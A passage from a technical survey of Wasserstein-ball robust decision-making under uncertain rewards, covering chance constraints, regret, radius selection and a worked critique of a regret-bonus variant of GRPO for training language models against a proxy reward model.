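from the objective. Moving only the worst outcomes lowers both the mean and the CVaR by as much as possible, so a single adversary can do both at once. With equal weights and α = 0.05, the multiplier is 10.5, so even a small radius has a large effect. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous states and unknown transitions, but likewise treats the distribution over rewards as given.

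### Chance constraints as stricter risk levels

A chance constraint requires a policy's reward to be at least y with probability at least 1 − ε. Maximising y means maximising a quantile of the reward, also called value at risk (VaR). The robust version requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in the ball.

If the centre is a point mass, the worst-case quantile equals the worst-case CVaR at α = ε, because the adversary's best strategy for both is to move a fraction ε of the probability to the same low reward. If the centre is spread out, some outcomes already lie below y, so the adversary can bring the quantile down to y with less transport, by lowering only the outcomes just above y until a fraction ε lies at or below it.

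Ruan and colleagues consider order-1 balls centred on an elliptical distribution, with the matching Mahalanobis norm as the transport cost. A distribution is elliptical if its density depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from a central point, as with the normal, multivariate t and logistic distributions. They show that a robust chance constraint at level ε holds exactly when the ordinary constraint holds for the ball's central distribution at a smaller level ε′ (Lemma 1). The other distributions in the ball need not be elliptical.

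For a normal centre, suppose the ordinary constraint at level ε places y at z standard deviations below the mean, and level ε′ places it at η. The adversary has to lower the outcomes between these two points to the lower one, and the required transport is

δ = η(ε − ε′) − [φ(z) − φ(η)]

where φ is the standard normal density. Going from 10% to 5% gives 1.645 × 0.05 − (0.1755 − 0.1031), or about 0.0099. This moves 5% of the probability by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. Going from 10% to 1% takes a radius of about 0.0605.

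With the matching cost, lowering a policy's reward by one of its own standard deviations takes the same amount of transport for every policy, so a given radius leads to the same stricter level for all of them. Under another norm, the level would depend on the policy.

In the three-option example with standard errors of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), independent normal errors and ε = 10%, the results are as follows.

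| Radius | Equivalent ordinary level | Best policy | Reward exceeded with 90% probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | (0.07, 0.93, 0) | 0.68 |
| 0.0099 | 5% | (0.06, 0.94, 0) | 0.65 |
| 0.0605 | 1% | (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 0.58 |

The policy hardly changes, but the guarantee is very sensitive to the radius. A radius of 0.0099 lowers worst-case expected reward by only about 0.01 standard deviations but lowers the quantile by 0.36.

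The equivalence also means that a stricter risk level alone can produce every policy that the ball can. Ruan and colleagues therefore tune only the risk level of the chance-constrained model in their experiments, not the radius. For ε below one half, the robust problem is a second-order cone program, like the worst-case expectation problem under an ℓ2 cost.

Robust chance constraints are harder to handle when the centre is not elliptical. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) examines one approach, which is to replace the quantile with the worst-case CVaR. CVaR is never higher than the quantile at the same level, so a policy that meets the CVaR requirement also meets the chance constraint, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

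### Combining average return with risk

Policies chosen for a good quantile can have a poor average return, and the reverse is also true. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose a return-risk model that maximises a weighted average of the worst-case expected return and the worst-case quantile:

⟨x, μ⟩ − wδ‖x‖₂ − (1 − w) η √(xᵀΣx)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the reward vector, w is the weight on expected return, and η is the number of standard deviations for the stricter level. The first penalty comes from a ball with an ℓ2 cost and the second from a ball with a Mahalanobis cost. Each penalty has its own adversary, so the two worst-case distributions may differ. The theory uses the same δ for both radii, although the first is in units of reward and the second in standard deviations.

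Brown and colleagues object to quantiles because a quantile does not reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. In the earlier case where A's reward falls to −2.0 one time in ten, always choosing A still has a 10% quantile of 1.0, so the possible disaster does not affect the quantile.

Ruan and colleagues defend the quantile because it can be estimated more reliably from small samples when rewards have heavy tails. They test this with two actions whose rewards follow a Student's t-distribution, the second shifted upwards by 5% to 25% of the size of the risk measure. With 1,000 samples per action, comparing quantiles identifies the better action more often than comparing CVaRs, and the advantage grows as the tails get heavier. The result is more convincing because the shift is larger in the CVaR test, which should make the better action easier to identify. It supports the claim that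 the quantile is easier to estimate, but does not address the objection about what the quantile measures.

Their two main experiments compare five models:

- worst-case expected return over a Wasserstein ball
- a chance-constrained model
- the return-risk model
- an older robust model
- BROIL

The first experiment uses randomly generated decision processes, and the second uses a machine replacement problem. In both, the models learn from between 100 and 500 reward samples. Both experiments run 100 repetitions at each sample size and use cross-validation to set the parameters. Ruan and colleagues score the policies by their mean reward and by the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles.

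On the random processes, the chance-constrained model did better on quantiles and the worst-case expectation model did better on the mean. The return-risk model was best under every criterion, and the older robust model was usually too conservative. On the machine problem, the return-risk model again matched or beat both its components and performed best overall.

The return-risk model includes its two components as special cases, so with good tuning it should at least match them. Its lead over BROIL is harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues credit both distributional robustness and the use of quantiles, but the two models differ in both, and scoring by quantiles favours the model that optimises them. Testing a return-risk model without the Wasserstein ball would have separated the two effects. Neither experiment compares different orders of the Wasserstein distance or uses a reward model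 trained on human comparisons.

### Ex post regret

In symbols, ex post regret is E[max R] − ⟨π, E[R]⟩, where max R is the highest reward in the vector drawn. The first term depends on the spread of R. Suppose the centre is a point mass on r̂, the order is 1 and rewards have no limits. The adversary can leave almost all the probability at r̂ and move a tiny share m by a length of δ/m. As m shrinks, the worst-case ex post regret approaches

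max r̂ − ⟨π, r̂⟩ + δ × max over i of ‖eᵢ − π‖_*

where eᵢ is the policy that always chooses option i. In Wang and colleagues' formula for ex ante regret, a single maximum covers both the estimate of option i and its distance from the policy, so a poor estimate makes an option less of a threat. In the ex post formula, the adversary can pick the option furthest from the policy however poor its estimate is, because an extreme enough move makes the estimate irrelevant.

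In the three-option example with an ℓ1 cost and δ = 0.5, always choosing A has a worst-case ex post regret of 0.50. The adversary can almost reach this by raising B's reward to 500.8 with probability 0.001. The mean reward vector is then (1.0, 1.3, 0.2), so the ex ante regret is only 0.30. The policy (0.7, 0.3, 0), which minimises worst-case ex ante regret, has a worst-case ex post regret of 0.56, because sometimes choosing B doesn't help when the adversary raises C's reward instead.

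Under ℓ1, the regret penalty is δ(1 − the smallest probability), so only a policy that gives every option some probability can reduce it. Such a policy is worthwhile once the radius δ exceeds the sum of the gaps between the top estimate and the others, here 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The optimal policy always chooses A below that radius and is uniform above it. With an ℓ2 cost, a mixed policy can be optimal at a smaller radius. At δ = 0.5 the best policy is about (0.76, 0.24, 0), although its worst-case regret of 0.69 is only slightly below the 0.71 of always choosing A.

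Raising the Wasserstein order penalizes long moves more heavily, and bounding the rewards rules them out. Either change restores hedging under the ℓ1 cost at δ = 0.5.

| Type of regret | Order | Possible rewards | Best policy | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante | any | unlimited | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.21 |
| Ex post | 1 | unlimited | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| Ex post | 1 | 0 to 1 | (0.58, 0.42, 0) | 0.29 |
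| Ex post | 2 | unlimited | (0.72, 0.28, 0) | 0.23 |
| Ex post | ∞ | unlimited | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.21 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the adversary does the most damage to a policy that always chooses A by setting the rewards to (0, 1, 0.2). This move has length 1.2, so its probability can be at most 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42, and the expected regret is also about 0.42. The best policy in the table balances this case against the opposite one, in which B's reward falls to zero.

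At order ∞, the adversary gains nothing by spreading probability over several vectors, so ex post and ex ante regret have the same worst case. For a point-mass centre, the choice between them therefore matters most when the ball allows rare, extreme errors. A developer whose reward model uses a bounded rating scale should include those bounds in the ambiguity set before using ex post regret with an order-1 ball.

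### Random utility functions

Economists and decision analysts use distributions over utility functions to describe people whose preferences vary. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Hannah, who is choosing between two jackets. She values jacket A at 0.9 in one mood and 0.4 in another, and always values jacket B at 0.5. If the first mood has a probability of at least one half, A has an expected utility of at least 0.65 and is the robust choice. If nothing is known about the probability, the worst case for A is 0.4 and the robust choice is B.

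Models that estimate one true utility function cannot represent Hannah's preferences, because no single function ranks A both above and below B. Hu and colleagues instead describe a person's utility by a random vector. Each entry is the gain in utility from one level of an attribute, such as price or style, to the next. The entries are non-negative and sum to one, which puts every utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

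For a fixed option, utility is linear in this vector, so the worst-case expected utility depends only on which mean vectors the ambiguity set allows, as in the mean-reward reduction. Hu and colleagues consider two ambiguity sets, neither of which is a Wasserstein ball. The first is an ellipsoid around the sample mean, shaped by the sample covariance, so the spread of the observed preferences affects the decision only through the set's shape. The second is a confidence region for the mean, obtained by resampling the observed preferences. They prefer the second because small samples can make the ellipsoid far too large.

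Spread matters more when people choose for themselves after learning their own utilities. Their average utility is then E[max R], the average of each person's highest utility, which also appears in ex post regret. In the divided population from section 1, the best single option, B, gives an average utility of 0.9, but letting each user choose gives 1.0. The difference of 0.1 is the ex post regret of always choosing B.

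*A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (Melo, Müller and Schlotter, 2023) studies choices of this kind when the distribution of individual differences may be misspecified or unknown. In standard models, the choice probabilities are the gradient of the average highest utility, and the paper shows that this remains true for the robust version. The robust model also generates correlations between the utilities of different options, which affect the average highest utility but not the expected reward of a single policy.

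## How the radius is chosen

The guarantees so far assume that the radius δ is large enough for the ball to contain the true reward distribution, or at least one with the same mean. A radius that is too small gives a false guarantee, while one that is too large loses reward by guarding against errors that the evidence makes implausible.

### Coverage and average performance

Let r* be the mean of the true reward distribution. If the ball contains that distribution with probability at least 1 − η, then with at least the same probability

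worst-case value of π ≤ ⟨π, r*⟩ for every policy π

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. The inequality holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for a policy that the decision maker chose with the same data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call such a bound a certificate and the probability that it holds its reliability. They look for decisions with a good certificate and high reliability, because nobody can compute a decision's true performance when the distribution is unknown.

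Covering every policy takes a larger radius than covering one. Suppose the errors in the three estimated rewards are independent and normal with standard error s, and the transport cost is ℓ2. For a policy fixed in advance, the radius of 1.64s from section 3 is enough for 95% confidence. A ball that contains the true mean covers every policy, but the radius must be about 2.80s for it to do so with 95% probability.

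A radius with good coverage may not give the highest average reward. With r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and s = 0.2, the 95% radius is 0.56, and the policy with the highest worst-case value is about (0.63, 0.37, 0), with a worst-case value of 0.52. But if the decision maker had no prior reason to favour any option and all the errors are equally large, the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true reward. Always choosing A is then best on average, and a radius of zero gives that policy.

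A positive radius can improve the average reward when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the standard errors are (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), as in section 3, and rewards of this kind are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best predictions of the true rewards are then 0.60 for A and 0.77 for B, because A's unreliable estimate should shrink much further towards 0.5. Under a Mahalanobis cost with a radius of 0.5, the robust policy (0.17, 0.83, 0) earns 0.74 on average, against 0.60 for always choosing A. This radius works well as a correction to the estimates, even though a ball that small contains the true reward vector only about 3% of the time.

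### Covering the whole distribution

Suppose the decision maker has N reward vectors, each from a randomly chosen user, and centres the ball on the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each vector. *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the distance between this distribution and the true one for any finite N. If the reward vectors have n ≥ 3 entries, the expected order-1 Wasserstein distance shrinks like N^(−1/n).

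The reason is geometric. Suppose reward vectors are spread evenly over an n-dimensional unit cube. Halving each side divides it into 2ⁿ smaller cubes. If N is much smaller than 2ⁿ, most of these contain no sample, and their probability has to travel to a sample in another cube. Halving the typical distance travelled requires cubes with sides half as long, and therefore 2ⁿ times as many samples. That is 8 times as much data with three reward entries, and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as much with 100. With 100 entries, going from a thousand samples to a million reduces the distance by only about 7%.

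Raising the order q does not speed up convergence while q stays below n/2. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the theorem, which shows that the expected q-th power of the order-q distance then shrinks like N^(−q/n), so the distance itself still shrinks like N^(−1/n). Heavy tails add another term, N^(−(k−q)/k), where k is the number of finite moments. At order 1, this term shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/2) only if the variance may be infinite.

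To turn this into a radius, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a second result of Fournier and Guillin, for distributions whose tails decay exponentially. For n ≥ 3 and distances up to 1, the probability that the true distribution lies outside a ball of radius δ is at most c₁ exp(−c₂Nδⁿ). Setting this equal to η and solving for δ gives

δ = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/n)

The constants depend on n and on the tails of the distribution. The confidence level hardly affects the radius when n is large. With 100 entries, raising it from 95% to 99.9% enlarges the radius by less than 1%. If the failure probability η also falls quickly enough with N, for example like exp(−√N), the robust decision provably converges to the true optimum.

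Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn nonetheless advise against using this radius in practice. The constants come from a proof and are larger than necessary, and the formula does not depend on the values in the data. The certificate can also be valid when the true distribution lies outside the ball, as the mean-reward reduction shows for rewards.

Chen and Paschalidis report a much faster rate, due to Zhao and Guan, when only finitely many reward vectors are possible. If no two of them are more than B apart, the radius is B√(2 log(1/η)/N). For the divided population's two reward vectors, B is 0.6 under ℓ1, so 1,000 users give a 95% radius of about 0.05.

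However, this formula has no term for the number of possible vectors, and without one it cannot hold for every finite N. Suppose there are a million possible responses and a million equally common types of user, each type assigning a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to the rest. The ℓ1 distance between any two types is 2. A sample of 1,000 users leaves out at least 99.9% of the types, so the distance between the sample distribution and the true one is at least 1.998, while the formula gives a radius of 0.15. The fast rate is safe only when the sample is large compared with the number of types.

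### Covering the mean or the decision

For expected reward and ex ante regret, the ball only has to contain a distribution with the true mean. The error in each entry of an average of N samples shrinks like N^(−1/2), so halving the radius requires four times as much data, whatever n is.

Suppose 100 responses each have 1,000 independent ratings with a standard deviation of one. Each response's mean rating then has a standard error of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. If the errors are normal, their average size is 0.80 standard errors, so the expected ℓ1 error is 100 × 0.80 × 0.032, or about 2.5. The expected ℓ2 error is about √100 × 0.032 = 0.32. The ℓ∞ error is the largest of the 100 errors, and a standard bound on its expected size is the standard error times √(2 log 200), or about 0.10.

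| Norm | Expected error | Radius for 95% coverage | Penalty for always choosing one response | Penalty for the uniform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 2.52 | 2.84 | 2.84 | 0.028 |
| ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

All three balls have the same coverage, but they give very different guarantees. As in section 3, an ℓ1 ball large enough to allow many small errors also allows one large error. Here, a single response can be off by 2.84, or 90 standard errors. Even a well-calibrated ℓ1 ball is therefore a poor choice for a decision maker who wants a tight bound on the value of one response.

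Blanchet, Kang and Murthy weaken the requirement further. In their method, as Chen and Paschalidis describe it, the ball only has to contain a distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly best decision would be optimal. They define a profile function, the smallest distance from the data to such a distribution, and use its 95% quantile to set the radius. For smooth problems the radius again shrinks like N^(−1/2). In logistic regression, the radius is the estimated 95% quantile of the norm of a certain normally distributed vector, whose covariance comes from the data, divided by √N. Rui Gao later proved finite-sample guarantees at a similar rate for a broad class of losses by bounding the loss of each decision instead of requiring the ball to contain the true distribution.

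The same idea applies to three options. If B is truly the best, the ball around r̂ must contain a vector in which B is at least as good as A. Under ℓ1 a radius of 0.2 is enough, which is also the radius at which B enters the robust policies. But this guarantee is weaker, because a policy's worst-case value over the ball can be higher than its true value. If the true rewards are (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), the ball does contain a vector in which B is at least as good as A, but the worst-case value of always choosing A is 0.8 over the ball, while its true value is 0.6.

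### Errors that more data do not remove

All these rates assume that the samples come from the distribution the decision maker cares about. If raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident or lengthy answers, the average converges to the wrong number, and an ambiguity set whose radius shrinks with N eventually excludes the true distribution.

Suppose raters overrate one response by 0.3 on average, individual ratings have a standard deviation of one, and the decision maker uses the usual 95% interval of 1.96/√N on either side of the mean. With 10 ratings the interval contains the true reward 84% of the time, because it is wide enough to absorb the bias. With 100 ratings it does so only 15% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. The radius should instead have two parts, roughly

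δ = (sampling error, which shrinks like N^(−1/2)) + (allowance for bias, which does not shrink)

Comparisons from the same raters cannot supply the second part.

Chen and Paschalidis give an exact expression for the radius needed to include the true distribution when a minority of the data is wrong. If a fraction q of the samples come from a bad distribution and the rest from the true one, the order-1 distance between the true distribution and the mixture is q times the distance between the true and bad distributions. For example, if 10% of raters misread the scale, they might record (0.2, 0.8, 1.0) instead of (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). These vectors are 1.6 apart under ℓ1, so the radius has to be at least 0.16. The ball still excludes the bad distribution at any radius below 1.44. Chen and Paschalidis acknowledge that the expression is hard to apply because neither distribution is known. Their argument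 also assumes the majority is right, so it cannot help with a bias that most raters share.

The reward model introduces another systematic error, which can go unnoticed when the average error on its training data is low. For example, if 1,000 responses are equally common in the data, the model might correctly score 999 of them at 0.5 but give the last a score of 1.0 when its true reward is 0. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises the score always gives the last response, with a regret of 0.5.

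Wang and colleagues' regret bound accounts for this by multiplying the average error by the relative exposure of section 6. Here the exposure is 1,000 and the bound is 2.0, which is more than the range of the rewards. In 2024, Fluri and co-authors proved more generally that a low enough average error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution, but that for any fixed average error some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. A radius based on the average error is therefore reliable only if the transport cost depends on how much data covers each response, or if the developer measures the error on responses that the optimised policy produces.

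### Cross-validation and bootstrapping

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping. In cross-validation, the decision maker sets aside part of the reward data, computes a robust policy from the rest for each candidate radius, and keeps the radius whose policy earns the most reward on the held-out data. Testing on separate data guards against the optimizer's curse from section 1.

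Cross-validation chooses the radius by average held-out performance, so it cannot distinguish between radii that produce the same policy, even if their guarantees differ. In the three-option example under ℓ1, the policy with the highest worst-case value changes only at radii of 0.2 and 1.4. If the held-out rewards average (0.6, 0.9, 0.2), always choosing A earns 0.60, the even split between A and B earns 0.75 and the uniform policy earns 0.57. Every radius between 0.2 and 1.4 produces the even split, which earns the most. Over that range its worst-case value falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and this value is a lower bound on the held-out average of 0.75 only at radii of 0.3 or more.

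Bootstrapping is better suited to coverage. The decision maker draws many new samples of size N, with replacement, from the original sample and measures how far each new sample's mean is from the original mean. The radius is the 95% quantile of these distances. This method adapts to the spread and correlation of the rewards and requires no unknown constants. However, neither method detects a bias shared by all the data.

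A developer with a single learned reward model has no reward vectors to hold out. Held-out comparisons can test the reward model but not the policy. To choose the radius, the developer needs an evaluator other than that reward model, because the policy with a radius of zero maximises the model's score by construction.

### Pilot comparison with a gold reward model

Wang and colleagues use a stronger "gold" reward model as that evaluator. They draw a small set of prompts, generate a modest number of responses to each from the initial policy, and score the responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The ℓ1 difference between the two sets of scores on a prompt gives a first guess for the radius. They then tune the remaining settings using gold scores on held-out prompts.

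This can reveal biases that more comparisons from the same raters would not, if the gold model does not share those biases. However, the pilot can miss errors because its responses come from the policy before optimisation. In the example with 1,000 responses, a pilot of 16 random responses misses the overrated one about 98% of the time and then finds no error. Repeating the pilot during training, with responses from the current policy, would make such misses less likely.

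A developer who tunes the radius on gold scores needs fresh data to report the result, because the optimizer's curse also tends to inflate the score of the best of many settings on one validation set.

### A budget that grows with drift

Reward models tend to be least reliable on responses unlike those they were trained on, so Wang and colleagues let the radius grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. On each prompt they set

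δ = δ₀ + α KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one, δ₀ a base budget from the pilot comparison, and α a coefficient to be tuned. The KL term changes only the radius. It does not enter the policy's objective as a penalty.

Their motivation is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Let h(y) be the absolute error of the proxy on response y. For every α > 0,

E_π[h] ≤ α KL(π ‖ π₀) + α log E_π₀[exp(h/α)]

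This is the inequality behind the effective reward in section 2, with −h in place of the score and α in place of β. The left side is the average error on the current policy's responses. The last term depends only on the initial policy, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant, which corresponds to the base budget δ₀.

Suppose, for example, that the initial policy gives flawed responses 1% of the time. The proxy overrates these responses by 2 and scores all others correctly, so the average error starts at 0.02. If training leads the policy to give only flawed responses, the KL divergence reaches log 100, about 4.6, and the average error rises to 2.

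| α | Base term | Bound after the drift | Bound after the drift without the base term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.02 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

When α is small, the bound is tight after the drift, but it stays above the true error only because the base term δ₀ is large. A large α makes the bound far too loose, and the base term then hardly matters. A developer who lowers α should therefore raise δ₀.

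The inequality gives more support for a radius that grows with KL divergence than for the details of the rule. It bounds the average error under the policy, whereas an ℓ1 radius limits the sum of errors over all responses, though Wang and colleagues call the two analogous. The inequality also implies that the policy's true reward is at least its estimated reward minus E_π[h]. Maximising the resulting lower bound means subtracting α KL(π ‖ π₀) from the objective, which is the ordinary KL penalty that their method leaves out. Moreover, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the reward model is wrong there. In the example, a move towards correctly scored responses with the same initial probability of 1% would enlarge the radius just as much.

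The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper includes the base budget, δ₀, but according to the appendix, the runs with a growing budget used only α times the KL estimate, smoothed over 20 updates and with no minimum or maximum. The radius in those runs therefore starts at zero, so training begins without hedging even if the proxy already makes errors on the initial policy's responses. Because they omit δ₀, these runs also do not test its pilot calibration.

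For α they tried 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and chose 10. Since this was the largest value in the sweep, the best value may be higher still. Their standard fixed budget, for comparison, is 40 for a group of 16 sampled responses, or 2.5 per response, which the growing budget passes once the KL divergence exceeds 4. (Section 9 compares the results.)

### The units of reward

The radius has the same units as the reward, and the coefficient α converts KL divergence into those units. A developer who multiplies all rewards by 10 must therefore multiply both the radius and α by 10 to get the same policy. This means Wang and colleagues' values of 40 and 10 are specific to their reward model.

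Bradley–Terry comparisons provide a natural scale for the radius. With a noise level β of 1, a reward gap of 0.5 between two responses means a 62% preference for the better one, and a gap of 1 means a 73% preference. An ℓ1 radius of 0.5 therefore allows an error that turns a 62% preference into an even split. People who know the raters can judge a radius expressed this way.

Scale also matters in the pilot comparison. If the proxy scores were r̂ and the gold scores 2r̂ + 0.5, as in section 5, the raw ℓ1 difference would give a large radius even though no hedging is needed. Wang and colleagues measure agreement between proxy and gold by how often both prefer the same response, which does not depend on scale, and plot each model's improvement on its own scale. They do not describe a step in the pilot that puts the two sets of scores on a common scale. A developer could do this by choosing the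 multiplier and constant that bring the gold scores closest to the proxy scores on the pilot responses, then basing the radius on the remaining difference.

### Fixing a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing avoids the choice of a radius. The decision maker names a target T for the expected reward and looks for the policy whose shortfall grows most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the centre P₀. Formally, the policy minimises the number k for which

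E_P[⟨π, R⟩] ≥ T − k W₁(P, P₀) for every distribution P

If rewards are unbounded, the mean-reward reduction and the dual norm simplify the problem. At distance zero the condition requires ⟨π, r̂⟩ ≥ T, and at very large distances it requires k ≥ ‖π‖_*. The best policy therefore has the smallest dual norm among those whose estimated reward reaches the target. The three-option example with an ℓ1 cost gives the following results.

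| Target | Policy | Shortfall per unit of distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) | 0.43 |

Each of these policies also maximizes the worst-case value at some radius, but the target makes the intermediate ones easier to select. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.2, every mixture from always choosing A to the even split has the same worst-case value of 0.8, so setting the radius does not determine which mixture to use, while setting a target of 0.95 does.

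The target is also easier to state without units. A decision maker could agree to give up a tenth of the gap between the best and worst estimates. Here that tenth is 0.08, so the target is 0.92 and the policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them would not change this policy.

Satisficing still requires some idea of how wrong the estimate might be. The even split falls short of its target of 0.90 by at most half the distance to the true distribution, but this bound is useful only if that distance is roughly known. The target also refers to estimated reward, so if the reward model's estimates are all too high, a policy can meet the target while its true reward falls short. Under an ℓ∞ cost, the method cannot choose between policies that reach the target, because k equals 1 for all of them.

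## Training language models with a reward-distribution ball

The water-filling policy of section 6 gives every option its own probability, which requires a complete list of the options and their estimated rewards. Such a list is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) allows about 10⁶⁴⁰ possible responses of 128 tokens. Training can only sample a few responses to each prompt, score them with the reward model and adjust the parameters. Wang and colleagues turn the ℓ1 regret objective into a training rule that works this way. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward, with the largest bonuses for responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives.

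### How regret becomes a bonus

Let πᵢ be the probability of response i, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. For any fixed rewards rᵢ,

∇ Σ πᵢrᵢ = Σ πᵢ rᵢ ∇ log πᵢ

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it from samples. Each sampled response contributes a term that raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward.

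Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Wang and colleagues build on, draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and turns their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how much changing a response's probability can improve the objective in one round of updates.

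Under the ℓ1 cost, minimising worst-case regret is the same as maximising

⟨π, r̂⟩ − max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)

The derivative of this objective with respect to πᵢ is r̂ᵢ + δ for the option with the largest index r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ, and r̂ᵢ for every other option. Ordinary policy-gradient training therefore reduces worst-case regret if it adds a bonus of δ to the reward of the option with the largest index. The adversary would raise this option's reward, and the bonus moves probability towards it.

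In the three-option example with δ = 0.5, suppose the current policy is (0.9, 0.1, 0). The indices are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.2, so B gets the bonus. This raises B's training reward to 1.3, compared with 1.0 for A, so training moves probability from A to B. Once B has more than 0.3, A has the largest index and gets the bonus instead. The two effects balance at (0.7, 0.3, 0), which is the water-filling policy.

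The same calculation for worst-case value subtracts δ from the reward of the option that the policy picks most often, whatever its proxy score.

### A smooth maximum

The response with the largest index among all possible responses is unlikely to be in a group of 16. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version,

τ log Σ exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ)

where the temperature τ sets how closely it follows the true maximum. The bonus for option i becomes δσᵢ, where the weights σᵢ are proportional to exp((r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ) and sum to one. For the policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) and τ = 0.1, the bonuses are about 0.06 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.002 for C. Most of the bonus still goes to B, but the rule no longer has to identify a single winner.

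The smooth maximum exceeds the true one by at most τ log n, where τ is the temperature and n is the number of possible responses. This bound is small for three responses, but for 10⁶⁴⁰ responses and the temperature of 2 used in the main experiment, it is about 2,900 units of reward, which is too loose to be useful. A lower temperature would tighten the bound but concentrate the weights on fewer responses, making the weights harder to estimate from a sample.

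### Importance weights

The group comes from the policy, but the weights σᵢ involve a sum over all responses. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each sampled term by the probability of drawing it. For sampled response k, define

uₖ = exp((r̂ₖ − δπₖ)/τ) / πₖ and wₖ = uₖ / (sum of u over the group)

The average of u over the group estimates the full sum in the denominator of σ, so G × wₖ × πₖ estimates σₖ, and the estimated bonus is δ × G × wₖ × πₖ.

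Wang and colleagues prove that the error of such estimates shrinks like 1/√G once the group is large enough. At 95% confidence, a group of 16 is large enough only if no importance weight can exceed about 1.35 times the average weight. Even with equal weights, the error bound for a group of 16 is too loose to be informative.

Another difficulty is that the probability of a whole response is extremely small. The implementation replaces πₖ with pₖ, the response's share of the group's total probability, and replaces δ with a scaled budget, δ × G/n. The final bonus is

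scaled budget × G × wₖ × pₖ

where wₖ also uses the scaled budget and pₖ. The extra computation is slight, because the model already supplies token probabilities as it writes. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

### What the bonus does within a group

If 16 equally likely responses have equal proxy rewards and the scaled budget is 40, each response has p = 1/16 and w = 1/16, so its bonus is 40 × 16 × 1/16 × 1/16 = 2.5. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which has also risen by 2.5, so the bonus cancels out and can affect training only when it differs between responses.

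The following groups all have 16 responses, a scaled budget of 40 and a temperature of 2.

| Group | Bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal rewards, equally likely | 2.50 each | 0 | 0 |
| One response scores 1 higher, all equally likely | 3.96 for that response, 2.40 for the others | 3.87 and −0.26 | 3.87 and −0.26 |
| Equal rewards, eight responses three times as likely as the other eight | 0.65 for the likelier ones, 2.28 for the rarer ones | 0 | −1 and +1 |

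In the second group, the bonus widens the reward gap from 1 to 2.56, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. In the third group, GRPO alone would provide no learning signal, but the bonus shifts probability towards the rarer responses.

Real groups can behave very differently from these, because small differences per token multiply over a whole response. If each of the 128 tokens in one response is 10% less likely than its counterpart in the others, the whole response is about 700,000 times less likely. Writing eₖ for exp((r̂ₖ − scaled budget × pₖ)/τ), the bonus equals

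scaled budget × G × eₖ / Σ (eⱼ/pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the group. A single response with a tiny share p makes this sum enormous and so shrinks every bonus. If 15 responses are equally likely, the last is 700,000 times rarer and the proxy rewards are equal, no bonus in the group reaches 0.0001. When the proxy rewards differ by ordinary amounts, such bonuses hardly affect the advantages, and training is almost the same as under GRPO.

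Wang and colleagues do not report how large the bonuses were during training. If the bonuses were usually this small, the regret correction could hardly explain a gain over GRPO. Treating the group as the complete list of options would avoid the problem, because the smooth weights would then need no division by probability. The paper does not test that version.

The hard-maximum variant has the opposite problem, because it gives the whole budget of 40 to the sampled response with the largest index. After normalisation, that response has an advantage of about 3.9 and the others about −0.3, almost regardless of their scores. If two of the others differ by 1 in proxy reward, their advantages differ by only about 0.1, so one noisy score can determine the update for the entire group.

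### Why the ℓ1 cost suits sampling

For a general transport cost, the adversary contributes δ‖eᵢ − π‖_* to the regret against option i, where eᵢ is the policy that always chooses option i. A sampled rule can use this term directly if the term depends only on the probability of the sampled response.

| Probabilities of the other two | Dual norm, ℓ1 cost | Dual norm, ℓ2 cost | Dual norm, ℓ∞ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
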